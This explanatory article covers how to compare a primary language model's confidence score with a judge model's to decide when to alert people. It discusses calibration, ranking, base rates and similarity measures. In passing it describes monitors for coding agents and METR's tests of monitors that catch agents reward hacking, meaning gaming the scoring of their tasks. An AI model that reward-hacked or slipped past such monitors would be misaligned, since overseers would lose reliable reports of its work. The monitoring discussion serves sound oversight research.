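# Comparing a model's confidence with a judge model's confidence to decide when to raise an alert

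## The two models, the two scores and the alert

When large language models answer questions and inspect documents in volumes too large for people to check, one way to choose which cases people should review is to run two models. A primary model produces an output and a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that a particular claim is true. A judge model then scores the same output, or the same input, and a rule compares the two numbers to decide whether to alert a person or another system. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, built a toolkit of such scores for catching false statements. They automated the job because reviewing every output by hand is impractical at scale, and reviewing a random sample is unlikely to be enough where mistakes are dangerous.

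A second model is useful because the primary model can be confident and wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, distinguish a model that lacks the answer, which shows in its spread-out probabilities, from a model that commits to a wrong answer with high confidence. A confident error gets the same high score as a confident correct answer, so no threshold on the primary model's score will separate the two. Recent models still make such errors. When Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had language models pick the better of two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly on only about 6% of pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, but its confidence was 0.9 or more in 53% of those mistakes. On the harder JudgeBench, the share was 68%.

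A second model can help even when there is no answer key. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that if two judges disagree about which tasks a third model completed correctly, at least one of them has made a mistake. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since both may have made the same mistake.

### From input to alert

Suppose a company wants to know when a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer) exposes a password. The process runs roughly like this:

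1. The primary model receives the input, here the transcript of a coding session.
2. It outputs a finding and a score, such as "leak, 0.85".
3. The judge model receives the transcript, and perhaps the primary model's finding as well, and returns its own score.
4. Some ordinary code restates both scores as probabilities of one claim and compares them.
5. If the comparison meets the alert rule, the system notifies somebody. Otherwise it stays silent, which is how most cases should end.

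In step 3, the judge may or may not see the first model's verdict. Seeing it gives the judge more information, but, as Li and colleagues note, it also makes the judge's errors depend on the first model's errors. In their system, the stronger judge does not see the verdict. In *Watcher*, a monitor for coding agents from the AI safety company Apollo Research, a small, fast model scores each proposed action, and a fuller evaluator reviews only the actions that the small model could not confidently approve. This evaluator does see the small model's assessment, and it reads more of the transcript than the small model does.

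Watcher shows who can receive an alert, although it applies thresholds to its scores and does not subtract one from the other. In the middle range of scores, Watcher asks the programmer to approve, deny or revise the action. Above a higher threshold, it can block the action and send its reasons to the coding agent, which adjusts and continues without human involvement. When a review of whole sessions finds a problem, the alert can go to a security team's Slack channel. A mistaken alert makes the agent retry, but it can make a security team less willing to read the next alert.

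### Passing on a detection, or questioning an answer

These alerts have two uses. In the detection setting, the primary model's output is a report that something has happened ("this coding session leaked a password"), and the alert passes the report on. In the answer setting, the output is an answer to a question, and the alert warns that the answer may be wrong.

GitHub's secret scanning is a practical example of detection. *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes an early GitHub experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo proposed possible passwords and the larger GPT-4 checked them. The check raised precision (the share of alerts that are correct) without lowering recall (the share of real passwords that the system finds). A later GitHub post, *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, describes a newer checking step that looks at how the code uses a suspicious string, for instance whether it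 ends up in a login request. GitHub tested this step on alerts that customers had already confirmed as false, and it removed 75.76% of them, against a target of 65%. Because the test included only false alerts, it can't show how many real secrets the step would also remove. GitHub reports only that detection performance stayed strong.

A judge that scores only the primary model's candidates can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch leaks that the primary model missed. To catch those, the judge must also score the sessions that the primary model passed as clean, which are most of the sessions.

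For the answer setting, Gorbett and Jana give the example of Llama-3-8B confidently answering "1942" when a user asks what year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the question and answer and assigns "1942" a low probability. This mismatch flags a likely error, and the flag might go to a human reviewer or to a program that asks the question again.

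Two high scores are therefore a reason to alert if the claim being scored is "a password leaked", but a reason not to alert if it is "this answer is correct".

### Putting both scores on one claim

Subtracting one model's score from the other's makes sense only if both scores are probabilities of the same statement, and very often they aren't. Suppose the primary model outputs "no leak, 0.9" and the judge outputs "leak, 0.9". The scores are equal, but a model's stated confidence, the score it writes out when asked, normally refers to its own output. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct. So the primary model has put the probability of a leak at 0.1, and the judge has put it at 0.9. The score gap, measured on the probability of a leak, is 0.8.

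The judge's score is the more ambiguous of the two, because a judge has more things to be confident about. Its 0.9 may be the probability that the event occurred, the probability that the primary model is right, or the probability that its own verdict is right. Here is what each reading implies when the primary model has output "no leak, 0.9":

| What the judge's 0.9 refers to | Judge's probability of a leak | Gap from the primary model's 0.1 |
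|---|---|---|
| "A leak occurred" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "The primary model is right" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Its own verdict, which is "leak" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Its own verdict, which is "no leak" | 0.1 | 0 |

The same pair of numbers is either complete agreement or a flat contradiction, and nothing in the numbers tells you which.

The two models' scores can be compared by expressing both as confidence that a leak occurred. How the judge's score, s, is converted depends on what it measures. If s is already the judge's confidence that a leak occurred, it needs no change. If s is the judge's confidence that the primary model is right, the converted score is s when the primary model reported a leak and 1 − s when it reported none. If s is the judge's confidence in its own verdict, the converted score is s for a verdict of "leak" and 1 − s for "no leak".

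Sometimes the conversion takes two steps. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge decides whether another model's answer is correct or incorrect, and that verdict can itself be right or wrong. Suppose the primary model reports "no leak" and a judge of this type returns "incorrect" with 0.9 confidence in its verdict. The probability that the primary model is right is then 0.1, so the probability of a leak is 0.9. Skipping either step would give a 0.1 probability of a leak instead.

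Even a single product can supply more than one kind of score. JEV, the commercial judge that Li and colleagues studied, returns probabilities and no text. When asked whether a statement is true, it can return the probability of "yes", say 0.2. When asked to choose between "yes" and "no", it returns a probability for each, and the researchers take the larger one as its confidence, which here is 0.8 for "no". With two options, the larger probability can't fall below 0.5, so if a column in a badly labelled log contains values like 0.3, it doesn't hold that kind of confidence.

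In the answer setting, the natural common claim is "the primary model's answer is correct". The primary model's stated confidence already refers to this claim. If the judge grades that answer, its score needs at most one flip, for example from "incorrect, 0.9" to 0.1. If the judge answers the question itself, flipping works only when there are exactly two possible answers. When the primary model answers "1942" and the judge answers "1941, 0.9", the judge's probability for "1942" is at most 0.1, and perhaps far less, because all the other years share that 0.1. If the judge's best guess is "1941, 0.4", its probability for "1942" could be anything from 0 to 0.4. It is better to ask the judge about "1942" directly.

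Asking directly is also a good idea in the detection setting, because models' probabilities do not add up exactly. Li and colleagues asked JEV both "is it A?" and "is it B?" about 48 examples in which one of the two had to be true. On average, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.045, so a gap of a few hundredths between converted scores is probably noise.

Some scores, such as severity ratings, can't be converted into probabilities. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), models graded the severity of coding sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, the agent had committed a website token to a configuration file, but tokens of that type are public by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the session a 1 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave it an 8. Both models could be certain that the token was in the file, but they differed over how much harm it could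 do, so dividing the 8 by 10 would not produce a probability. A loose claim such as "a leak occurred" causes a similar problem, since one model may count a public token as a leak and the other may not. It is better to have both models assess a more specific claim, such as "The session exposed a working, private credential."

### Calibration and ranking

A score can refer to the right claim and still be a poor probability. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the claims are true. Of 100 claims scored 0.8, about 80 should be true, though calibration can't identify the 20 that are false. Real judges are quite poorly calibrated. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that answer A was better than answer B for 490 pairs. When its estimate was between 0.8 and 1, the average was 0.88, but A won 76% of the time. When its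 estimate was between 0.6 and 0.8, the average was 0.69, but A won 46% of the time, so the judge's mild preferences for A were slightly less accurate than a coin toss.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gap between confidence and accuracy in one number. The standard method, described in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), sorts cases into groups with similar scores, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those distances, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.8, a distance of 0.1. On the other 30 its confidence is 0.6 and its accuracy is 0.4, a distance of 0.2. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. Wang and colleagues measured a much higher ECE, 0.84, for GPT-4.1-mini on Humanity's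 Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The model's average stated confidence was 0.91, so the result is consistent with an accuracy of about 7%.

AUROC measures whether the scores put cases in the right order. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two sessions with leaks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one leaky and one clean session. The leaky session scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC can also fall below 0.5. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports values between 0.32 and 0.49 for three Qwen3.5 models acting as judges, using the probabilities of their answer tokens as scores, because those scores tended to be higher when the judge was wrong.

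A model can have a perfect AUROC and a very poor ECE. If 10 of 100 sessions contain leaks, a model could assign a leak probability of 0.95 to every leaky session and 0.90 to every clean one. Its AUROC would be 1 because every leaky session ranks above every clean one, but its ECE would be about 0.8 because the 90 clean sessions all have a leak probability of 0.90. A model that assigns 0.1 to every session would instead have an ECE of 0, since 10% of the sessions contain leaks, and an AUROC of 0.5, since leaky and clean sessions get the same score.

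This also happens outside toy examples. Li and colleagues showed JEV the same four candidate answers in four different orders and averaged the probabilities. AUROC improved from 0.815 to 0.854, but ECE worsened from 0.046 to 0.106.

For an alert that depends on a single score, ranking is most of what matters, since an operator can move the threshold to wherever it works (0.92 in the example above). When an alert compares two scores, their actual values matter too. For example, the model with the 0.95s and 0.90s could be compared with a well-calibrated judge that gives clean sessions a leak probability near 0. The two models rank leaky sessions above clean ones equally well, but their scores differ by about 0.9 on every clean session. A rule that treats a large gap as disagreement would fire 90 times in 100 only because one model's scores run high. An operator also can't look up whether a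 given model's scores run high, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Base rates and what an alert is worth

The probability that an alert is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event or error is present. Neither ECE nor AUROC measures that probability.

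Suppose 20 of 1,000 coding sessions contain a leak, a base rate of 2%, and the system raises 50 alerts, 15 of them on sessions with leaks. The other 35 alerts are false alarms, and the 5 leaks without an alert are missed cases. Precision is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The same terms apply when the system checks answers for errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two failure rates, how often it rejects a correct answer and how often it accepts a wrong one. If the judge's rejection triggers the alert, a rejected correct answer is a false alarm and an accepted wrong answer is a missed case.

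A low base rate sharply reduces precision. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested monitors that check records of agents' work for reward hacking, in which an agent games the scoring of its task. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.96, and at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad ones. If 1% of 10,000 runs are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of them at this setting finds 90 bad runs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. If half the runs were bad, the same monitor's precision would be about 95%.

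People who build alarms for computer break-ins have long known that when break-ins are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine if it also flags one in a thousand harmless records. For two thirds to be genuine, it can flag only one in a hundred thousand. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system long before its alarms became as unreliable as 2%, since studies of industrial control rooms suggested that operators give up when about half the alarms are false.

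Wrong answers are usually much more common than break-ins or leaked passwords, so high precision is easier to reach when alerts flag wrong answers. OLMo-7B, one of the small models that Gorbett and Jana tested, got 44% of its questions wrong on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so random alerts would have had a precision of 44%. A precision of 60% would be a modest improvement on that, but it would be remarkable for alerts about leaked passwords.

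## How the scores are obtained and how reliable each is alone

There are five main ways to get a confidence score from a model, and some of them need token probabilities. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some providers let customers see these probabilities.

| Method | What the score is | Needs token probabilities? | Extra model calls |
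|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes when asked | No | None, or one if the request comes separately |
| Token probability | The model's probability for the word "yes", or for the answer it chose | Yes | None |
| Repeated sampling | The share of repeated answers that agree | No | Several |
| Decision model | A probability for each permitted answer, in place of text | No, the service returns the probabilities itself | None |
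| Reasoning-based score | A number that a separate program computes from the judge's written reasoning | No | None |

The primary model and the judge needn't use the same method, and often can't if they come from different providers.

### Asking for a number

Any model that writes text can state a confidence, so asking for one is often the only method available. According to Wang and colleagues, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. More recent experiments have examined whether models act on the confidence they state.

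Wang and colleagues gave ten models the questions of Humanity's Last Exam and told them how answers would be scored. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer earned 0. If a model's chance of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, which is positive only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100.

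The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was 100. Their stated confidence barely changed, so higher confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choice to answer or decline matched what its stated confidence implied on only 26% of questions. An instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

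The researchers then used code to apply the threshold to the confidence the models had stated. All ten models scored better. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. This supports having ordinary code, rather than the model, decide what to do with the score. However, a model that declined every question would have averaged 0, and none of the ten reached that. On questions this hard, their stated confidence wasn't good enough to identify the answers worth giving.

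Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They recorded the confidence of GPT-4o and three other models on 1,000 four-choice factual questions, then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, mostly when its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 0.77. The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly by adding a pattern to its activations, computed from its more and less confident answers. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest setting that lowered confidence and 7% at the strongest setting that raised it.

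The two results probably differ because of the prompts. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Wang and colleagues gave only a penalty, and the model had to work out its own threshold from it. Even the more direct prompt didn't work on every model. Kumaran and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions. When they told models to decline below a given confidence, Gemma mostly didn't follow the instruction until they tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most refusals. So models seem to have a confidence signal that can steer their behaviour, but an operator can't count on it doing so under any given prompt.

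An alert that uses stated confidence needs the model to give lower numbers to wrong answers, but doesn't need the model to act on those numbers. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The correlation between the two scores was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so switching from one to the other would change which answers look doubtful.

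Asking a model to express its confidence in words instead of numbers also has problems. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" in 13 models on 11 datasets. It measured the confidence behind each phrase by how consistently a model repeated the claim when it answered the question again. Different phrases corresponded to similar levels of confidence, and the level for each phrase changed between tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one part of a dataset differed by about 0.11 from its confidence on the rest of that dataset, and by about 0.26 from its confidence on other datasets.

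### Asking a judge about specific faults

A judge's stated confidence can become much more reliable when the judge is asked better questions. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services system in which a model writes rules for spotting web requests that exploit known security flaws. When the model also stated its confidence in a rule it had written, the number was always between 0.7 and 0.9 and didn't help to tell good rules from bad ones.

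The researchers then had a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimate the probability of each of two faults. The rule might miss some malicious requests, or it might detect something that merely correlates with the flaw and so flag innocent visitors. The system subtracts each estimate from 1 and multiplies the results. If the estimates are 0.2 and 0.3, the rule's score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

On 100 rules, this score had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17, so it ranked rules fairly well but its calibration was mediocre. Asking about problems with the rule worked better than asking whether it was correct, and specific questions about false positives and false negatives worked better than vaguer ones.

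There are three reasons to be careful with the 0.75. The multiplication is exact only if the two faults are independent. If each fault has a probability of 0.3, multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives 0.49, but the chance of a faultless rule could be anywhere from 0.4 (if the faults never occur together) to 0.7 (if they always do). The researchers also counted a rule as good if, on real traffic, more than 70% of the addresses it matched had a malicious reputation. This test detects rules that flag innocent visitors fairly well, but it is poor at detecting rules that miss attacks, which the judge's first estimate was about. Finally, Claude models both wrote and judged the rules, so the judge may have favoured work like its own, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

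They also compared two complete runs on fifty vulnerabilities, one with the judge and one without. Adding the judge cut false positives by 67% without reducing the number of good rules. But in the run with the judge, the model also received the judge's written reasons before trying again, while in the other run it received only the number of tests its rule had passed. Some of the gain may come from the better feedback rather than the score.

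### Reading a token's probability

A judge that must answer "A" or "B" computes a raw number, called a logit, for each answer. The probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's logit minus B's. This probability reaches 0.999 when d is only about 7, so a judge with a clear preference can easily produce a probability close to 1.

When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini return its verdicts as JSON, a format that other programs can read, more than 99% of its token probabilities were above 0.999. These probabilities were nearly useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.37 on checks of news summaries, 0.52 on general facts and 0.51 on scientific claims. A token probability measures how predictable the next token is, given everything before it. If a judge has just argued that a claim is false, "no" is a near-certain next word whether or not the argument is sound.

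The three Qwen3.5 models had AUROCs from 0.32 to 0.49, with the lowest values on news summaries. Scores with an AUROC far below 0.5 can still be useful, because reversing them turns 0.32 into 0.68. For the largest model on news summaries, reversal would have beaten VERDI, the more elaborate method that Qi and colleagues propose, which reached 0.64. But on general facts the same model's AUROC was 0.48, so reversal would gain almost nothing. An operator would need answers of known correctness from the same task to find out whether reversal would help.

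Probabilities crowded near 1 can still be useful if they put the cases in a sensible order. Kumaran and colleagues found DeepSeek's raw token probabilities very overconfident and corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fixed number. They chose 29.3, using questions with known answers. With two options, dividing by 29.3 turns a probability of 0.999999 into 0.62. This spreads the scores out but can't fix a bad order. Here the order was already good, with an AUROC of 0.83. Qi and colleagues also had some success with raw token probabilities on data from their employer, the job site Indeed. The AUROC was 0.91 for a check on whether a text made any claims about a job seeker, but only 0.60 for a check on exaggerated promises.

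Token probabilities are often unavailable. According to Qi and colleagues, no Claude model provided them as of March 2026, and OpenAI's reasoning models didn't return them while reasoning was on. An operator can get them from GPT-5.4 only by switching reasoning off, which probably makes it a weaker judge.

### Asking several times

Repeated sampling needs no special access to the model. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026), the judge answers the same question ten times with some randomness, and its confidence is the share of answers that match the majority. If eight of the ten choose A, the confidence is 0.8.

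The researchers compared the three methods on JudgeBench. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.45 for token probabilities and 0.47 for repeated sampling, so making ten times as many calls did not improve calibration. GPT-4o was right on only about half the pairs, and its confidence was higher than that with every method. Stronger judges were better calibrated. For example, DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12.

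Repetition exposes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built questions that tend to produce such consistent mistakes. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong person 24% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it stated the relevant facts correctly when the researchers asked about them separately.

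Hu and colleagues then tried to detect such errors in Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are, had an AUROC of 0.53. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between an answer and the repeated ones, reached 0.58. A checking program with access to both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. The comparison isn't fair because the program had information the other methods lacked, but it suggests that a judge with access to evidence may help more than many more samples from the primary model.

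### Models that return only probabilities

Decision models, such as JEV, are cheap and fast because they write no text, and their providers present the probabilities they output as a measure of certainty. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error, from false facts to broken instructions. They also tested GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, which had to state its probabilities.

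All six models were overconfident. For four of the decision models, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12, and ECE was between 0.083 and 0.136. Both the gap and the ECE were larger for GPT-6 Luna, the fifth decision model (0.18 and 0.187), and for GPT-6 Sol (0.16 and 0.157). The decision models' confidence was only moderately useful for identifying wrong verdicts, with average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.73.

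GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its errors. Luna gave confidence that high to 65% of its verdicts, and only 77% of those were right. The other decision models did so for between 10% and 30% of their errors.

A judge's average calibration is weak evidence of how it will do on a new task or kind of document. Among the five decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the overconfidence gap, and the choice of model explained 15%. Luna, for example, did especially badly at spotting claims that a supplied document doesn't support. At every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95, it was right less than half the time, largely because it flagged 70% of the responses that had no unsupported claims.

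JEV has had the closest study. Li and colleagues counted how often it was wrong when its confidence was 0.9 or more:

| Test | Judgments at 0.9 or more | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (ordinary comparisons of two answers) | 1,155 of 1,500 | 24 | 2.1% |
| JudgeBench (harder comparisons) | 138 of 350 | 9 | 6.5% |
| HaluEval (answers checked against evidence) | 2,491 of 3,000 | 171 | 6.9% |

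The HaluEval rate is probably too high, because many of the benchmark's labels are wrong. When people rechecked a sample of 240 answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors remained. JEV was also confident on 77% of the RewardBench pairs but only 39% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, which is a good sign. Even a probability of 1 doesn't mean certainty. Across all three tests, JEV returned a 1 on 2,332 items and was wrong on about 2% of them by the benchmarks' labels.

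JEV's confidence is less reliable when the worse answer is the more elaborate one. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, its error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was 7.9% in those cases and 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. On 200 general responses with no reference text to check them against, JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. GPT-5.4 did similarly, with 56% agreement and an average confidence of 0.96.

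Li and colleagues also tried temperature scaling on JEV. The best temperature was 0.65 for RewardBench, which makes scores more extreme, but 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, which pull scores toward the middle. On new examples, the corrections improved the probabilities on HaluEval but made them slightly worse on the other two datasets. This fits the finding that the dataset matters more than the model, and it means an operator can't fit one correction for a judge and use it on every dataset.

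### Scoring the judge's reasoning

VERDI tries to find bad verdicts by looking for trouble in the judge's written reasoning. The judge splits an output into separate claims, checks each against a source document and then gives a verdict. A program computes three numbers from what it wrote:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of reasoning steps whose conclusions support the final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side, so it is 1 if all the claims came out the same way and 0.5 if they split evenly.
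- The evidence grounding score is the share of the judge's quotations that really appear in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

The program also counts the words, hedges, negations and quotations. A logistic regression, fitted to verdicts that people have marked right or wrong, combines all seven numbers into one score.

For GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI's AUROC was 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on general facts and 0.91 on scientific claims, far higher than the token probabilities' AUROC. The range was 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 models. On three of Indeed's own checks, sending the 17% to 23% of verdicts with the lowest scores to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The researchers chose those cut-offs to get the best result, so a system in use might do somewhat worse.

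The three structural signals account for less of this than one might expect. In a separate comparison, they reached 0.57 on news summaries, 0.70 on general facts and 0.72 on Indeed's data, while the four simple counts alone reached 0.63, 0.69 and 0.84. The combination also transfers poorly to other data. A regression fitted to Indeed's data had an AUROC of 0.52 on news summaries, barely better than chance.

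An example from Qi and colleagues shows one weakness. A judge checks three claims about a job applicant against a résumé and finds two true and one invented. Under the instructions, a single invented claim fails the text, so the verdict is clearly "fail". Yet the claim-level margin is only 2/3, and VERDI gives the verdict moderate confidence.

More basically, reasoning can be consistent and still wrong. In 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors on general facts, at least 80% of the reasoning steps supported the mistaken verdict. Typically, the judge misread the evidence at the start, and its later steps followed sensibly from that mistake. A second model might catch the error if it doesn't misread the evidence in the same way.

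### What happens when both scores are near 1

Suppose an operator compares GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6 Luna. Sol's confidence is at least 0.9 on 88% of items and Luna's on 65%, so both must be that confident on at least 53% of items. On these items, their probabilities for the claim differ by at most 0.1 if their verdicts match, whether the shared verdict is right or wrong, and by at least 0.8 if their verdicts are opposite. So on more than half the items, the gap between their probabilities shows little more than whether the verdicts match, which the operator could have seen without asking for confidence.

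Comparing the two scores fails if even one of them is uninformative. Suppose the primary model is like the rule writer in RuleForge, which always states a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, whatever the quality of its work. If the system alerts when the judge's score is more than 0.3 lower, it will always alert when the judge's score is below 0.4, never when it is above 0.6, and more or less arbitrarily in between. The system is then applying a threshold to the judge's score, with some noise from the primary model.

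Obtaining the two scores by different methods can also create a gap when the models don't disagree. A primary model's token probability for an answer might be 0.9995, while a judge prompted for a numerical rating gives the same answer 0.85. The gap of about 0.15 could reflect real disagreement, or it could come entirely from the methods. To tell which, the operator has to know what each model's scores usually look like on that task, for both right and wrong answers.

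## What it means for two confidence scores to be similar

Whether two confidence scores count as similar depends on the measure. Suppose the primary model gives a probability of 0.99 that a coding session leaked a password, and the judge gives 0.90. For another session, they give 0.55 and 0.46. The scores differ by 0.09 both times. But in the first session, the judge's probability that there was no leak is ten times the primary model's (0.10 compared with 0.01). In the second, both models are close to 50/50, although their scores are on opposite sides of 0.5.

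### Measures for a single case

Call the primary model's probability p and the judge's q, with both already converted to the same claim.

The absolute gap, |p − q|, corresponds to a difference in expected errors. If the primary model gives each of 1,000 sessions a score of 0.99 and the judge gives each 0.90, the primary model's scores imply 10 sessions without a leak and the judge's imply 100. With scores of 0.55 and 0.46, the figures are 450 and 540. The difference is 90 in both cases, so the two pairs are equally far apart if every mistake is equally bad.

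The gap in log-odds treats them very differently. The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The gap is

|ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))|.

The log-odds gap is the difference between the two scores' log-odds, and it measures how much evidence separates the two models. It is 4.60 − 2.20 = 2.40 for 0.99 and 0.90, but only 0.20 − (−0.16) = 0.36 for 0.55 and 0.46. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 requires evidence 11 times as likely in a session with a leak as in one without, while moving from 0.46 to 0.55 requires evidence only 1.4 times as likely. This measure suits a system that acts automatically and can tolerate very few mistakes, since an error rate of 1 in 10 could be unacceptable where 1 in 100 is fine.

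Log-odds work badly for scores that cluster near 1. The log-odds gap between 0.999 and 0.9999 is 2.30, almost as large as the gap between 0.90 and 0.99, though the first gap may mean nothing if the model is overconfident. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the code needs to cap scores just below 1 before converting them.

A simpler approach sorts scores into bands, such as low (below 1/3), medium, and high (above 2/3), and calls two scores similar if they share a band. Both pairs then count as similar. Bands make sense when each leads to a different action, such as ignoring a session, queueing it for review or notifying someone at once. However, 0.66 and 0.67 fall in different bands even though they are much closer together than 0.34 and 0.66, which share one. With only two bands, split at 0.5, the scores 0.55 and 0.46 become opposite verdicts. This matters if the system must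 act on a yes or a no, but it exaggerates the disagreement between two models that are both close to undecided.

The percentile gap compares each score with the same model's past scores. If F_P(p) is the share of the primary model's past scores at or below p, and F_Q(q) is the equivalent for the judge, the gap is |F_P(p) − F_Q(q)|. Suppose the primary model is usually very confident and the judge is more cautious, so that 0.99 from the primary model and 0.90 from the judge are both at the 60th percentile. The percentile gap is then 0. But 0.55 might be at the primary model's 2nd percentile and 0.46 at the judge's 30th, a gap of 28 points, because low scores are much rarer for the primary model than for the judge. Percentiles are useful when a model ranks cases sensibly but gives them scores in a narrow range. They can't show whether a leak occurred, since some session will rank at the top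 even in a week with no leaks.

When each model spreads its probability over several answers, a divergence can compare the whole distributions. infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where M is the average of the two distributions and H is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The result runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no answer in common. With just two answers, "leak" and "no leak", it is 0.032 for 0.99 and 0.90 and 0.006 for 0.55 and 0.46. It therefore orders the pairs as log-odds do, but stays finite when a score reaches 1.

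| Measure | 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.55 and 0.46 | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0.09 | 0.09 | Neither |
| Log-odds gap | 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 and 0.46 |
| Same band, three bands | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Same side of 0.5 | Yes | No | 0.99 and 0.90 |
| Percentile gap, with the invented histories | 0 | 28 points | 0.99 and 0.90 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.032 bits | 0.006 bits | 0.55 and 0.46 |

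A divergence is most useful when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose both models give "1942" a probability of 0.6, but the primary model gives the remaining 0.4 to "1941" and the judge gives it to "1943". The absolute gap on "1942" is 0, while the divergence is 0.4 bits. The models' different second choices matter if the system will fall back on the second choice, but not if the alert only concerns whether "1942" is right.

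The Jensen-Shannon divergence also ignores the order of the answers. If one model assigns all its probability to a failure severity of 7 out of 10, the divergence is 1 bit whether the other model assigns all its probability to 8 or to 1. Earth mover's distance measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 in the first case and 6 in the second. For this reason, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) chose it in *Quantiles, Not Points* to compare judges' ratings with human ratings.

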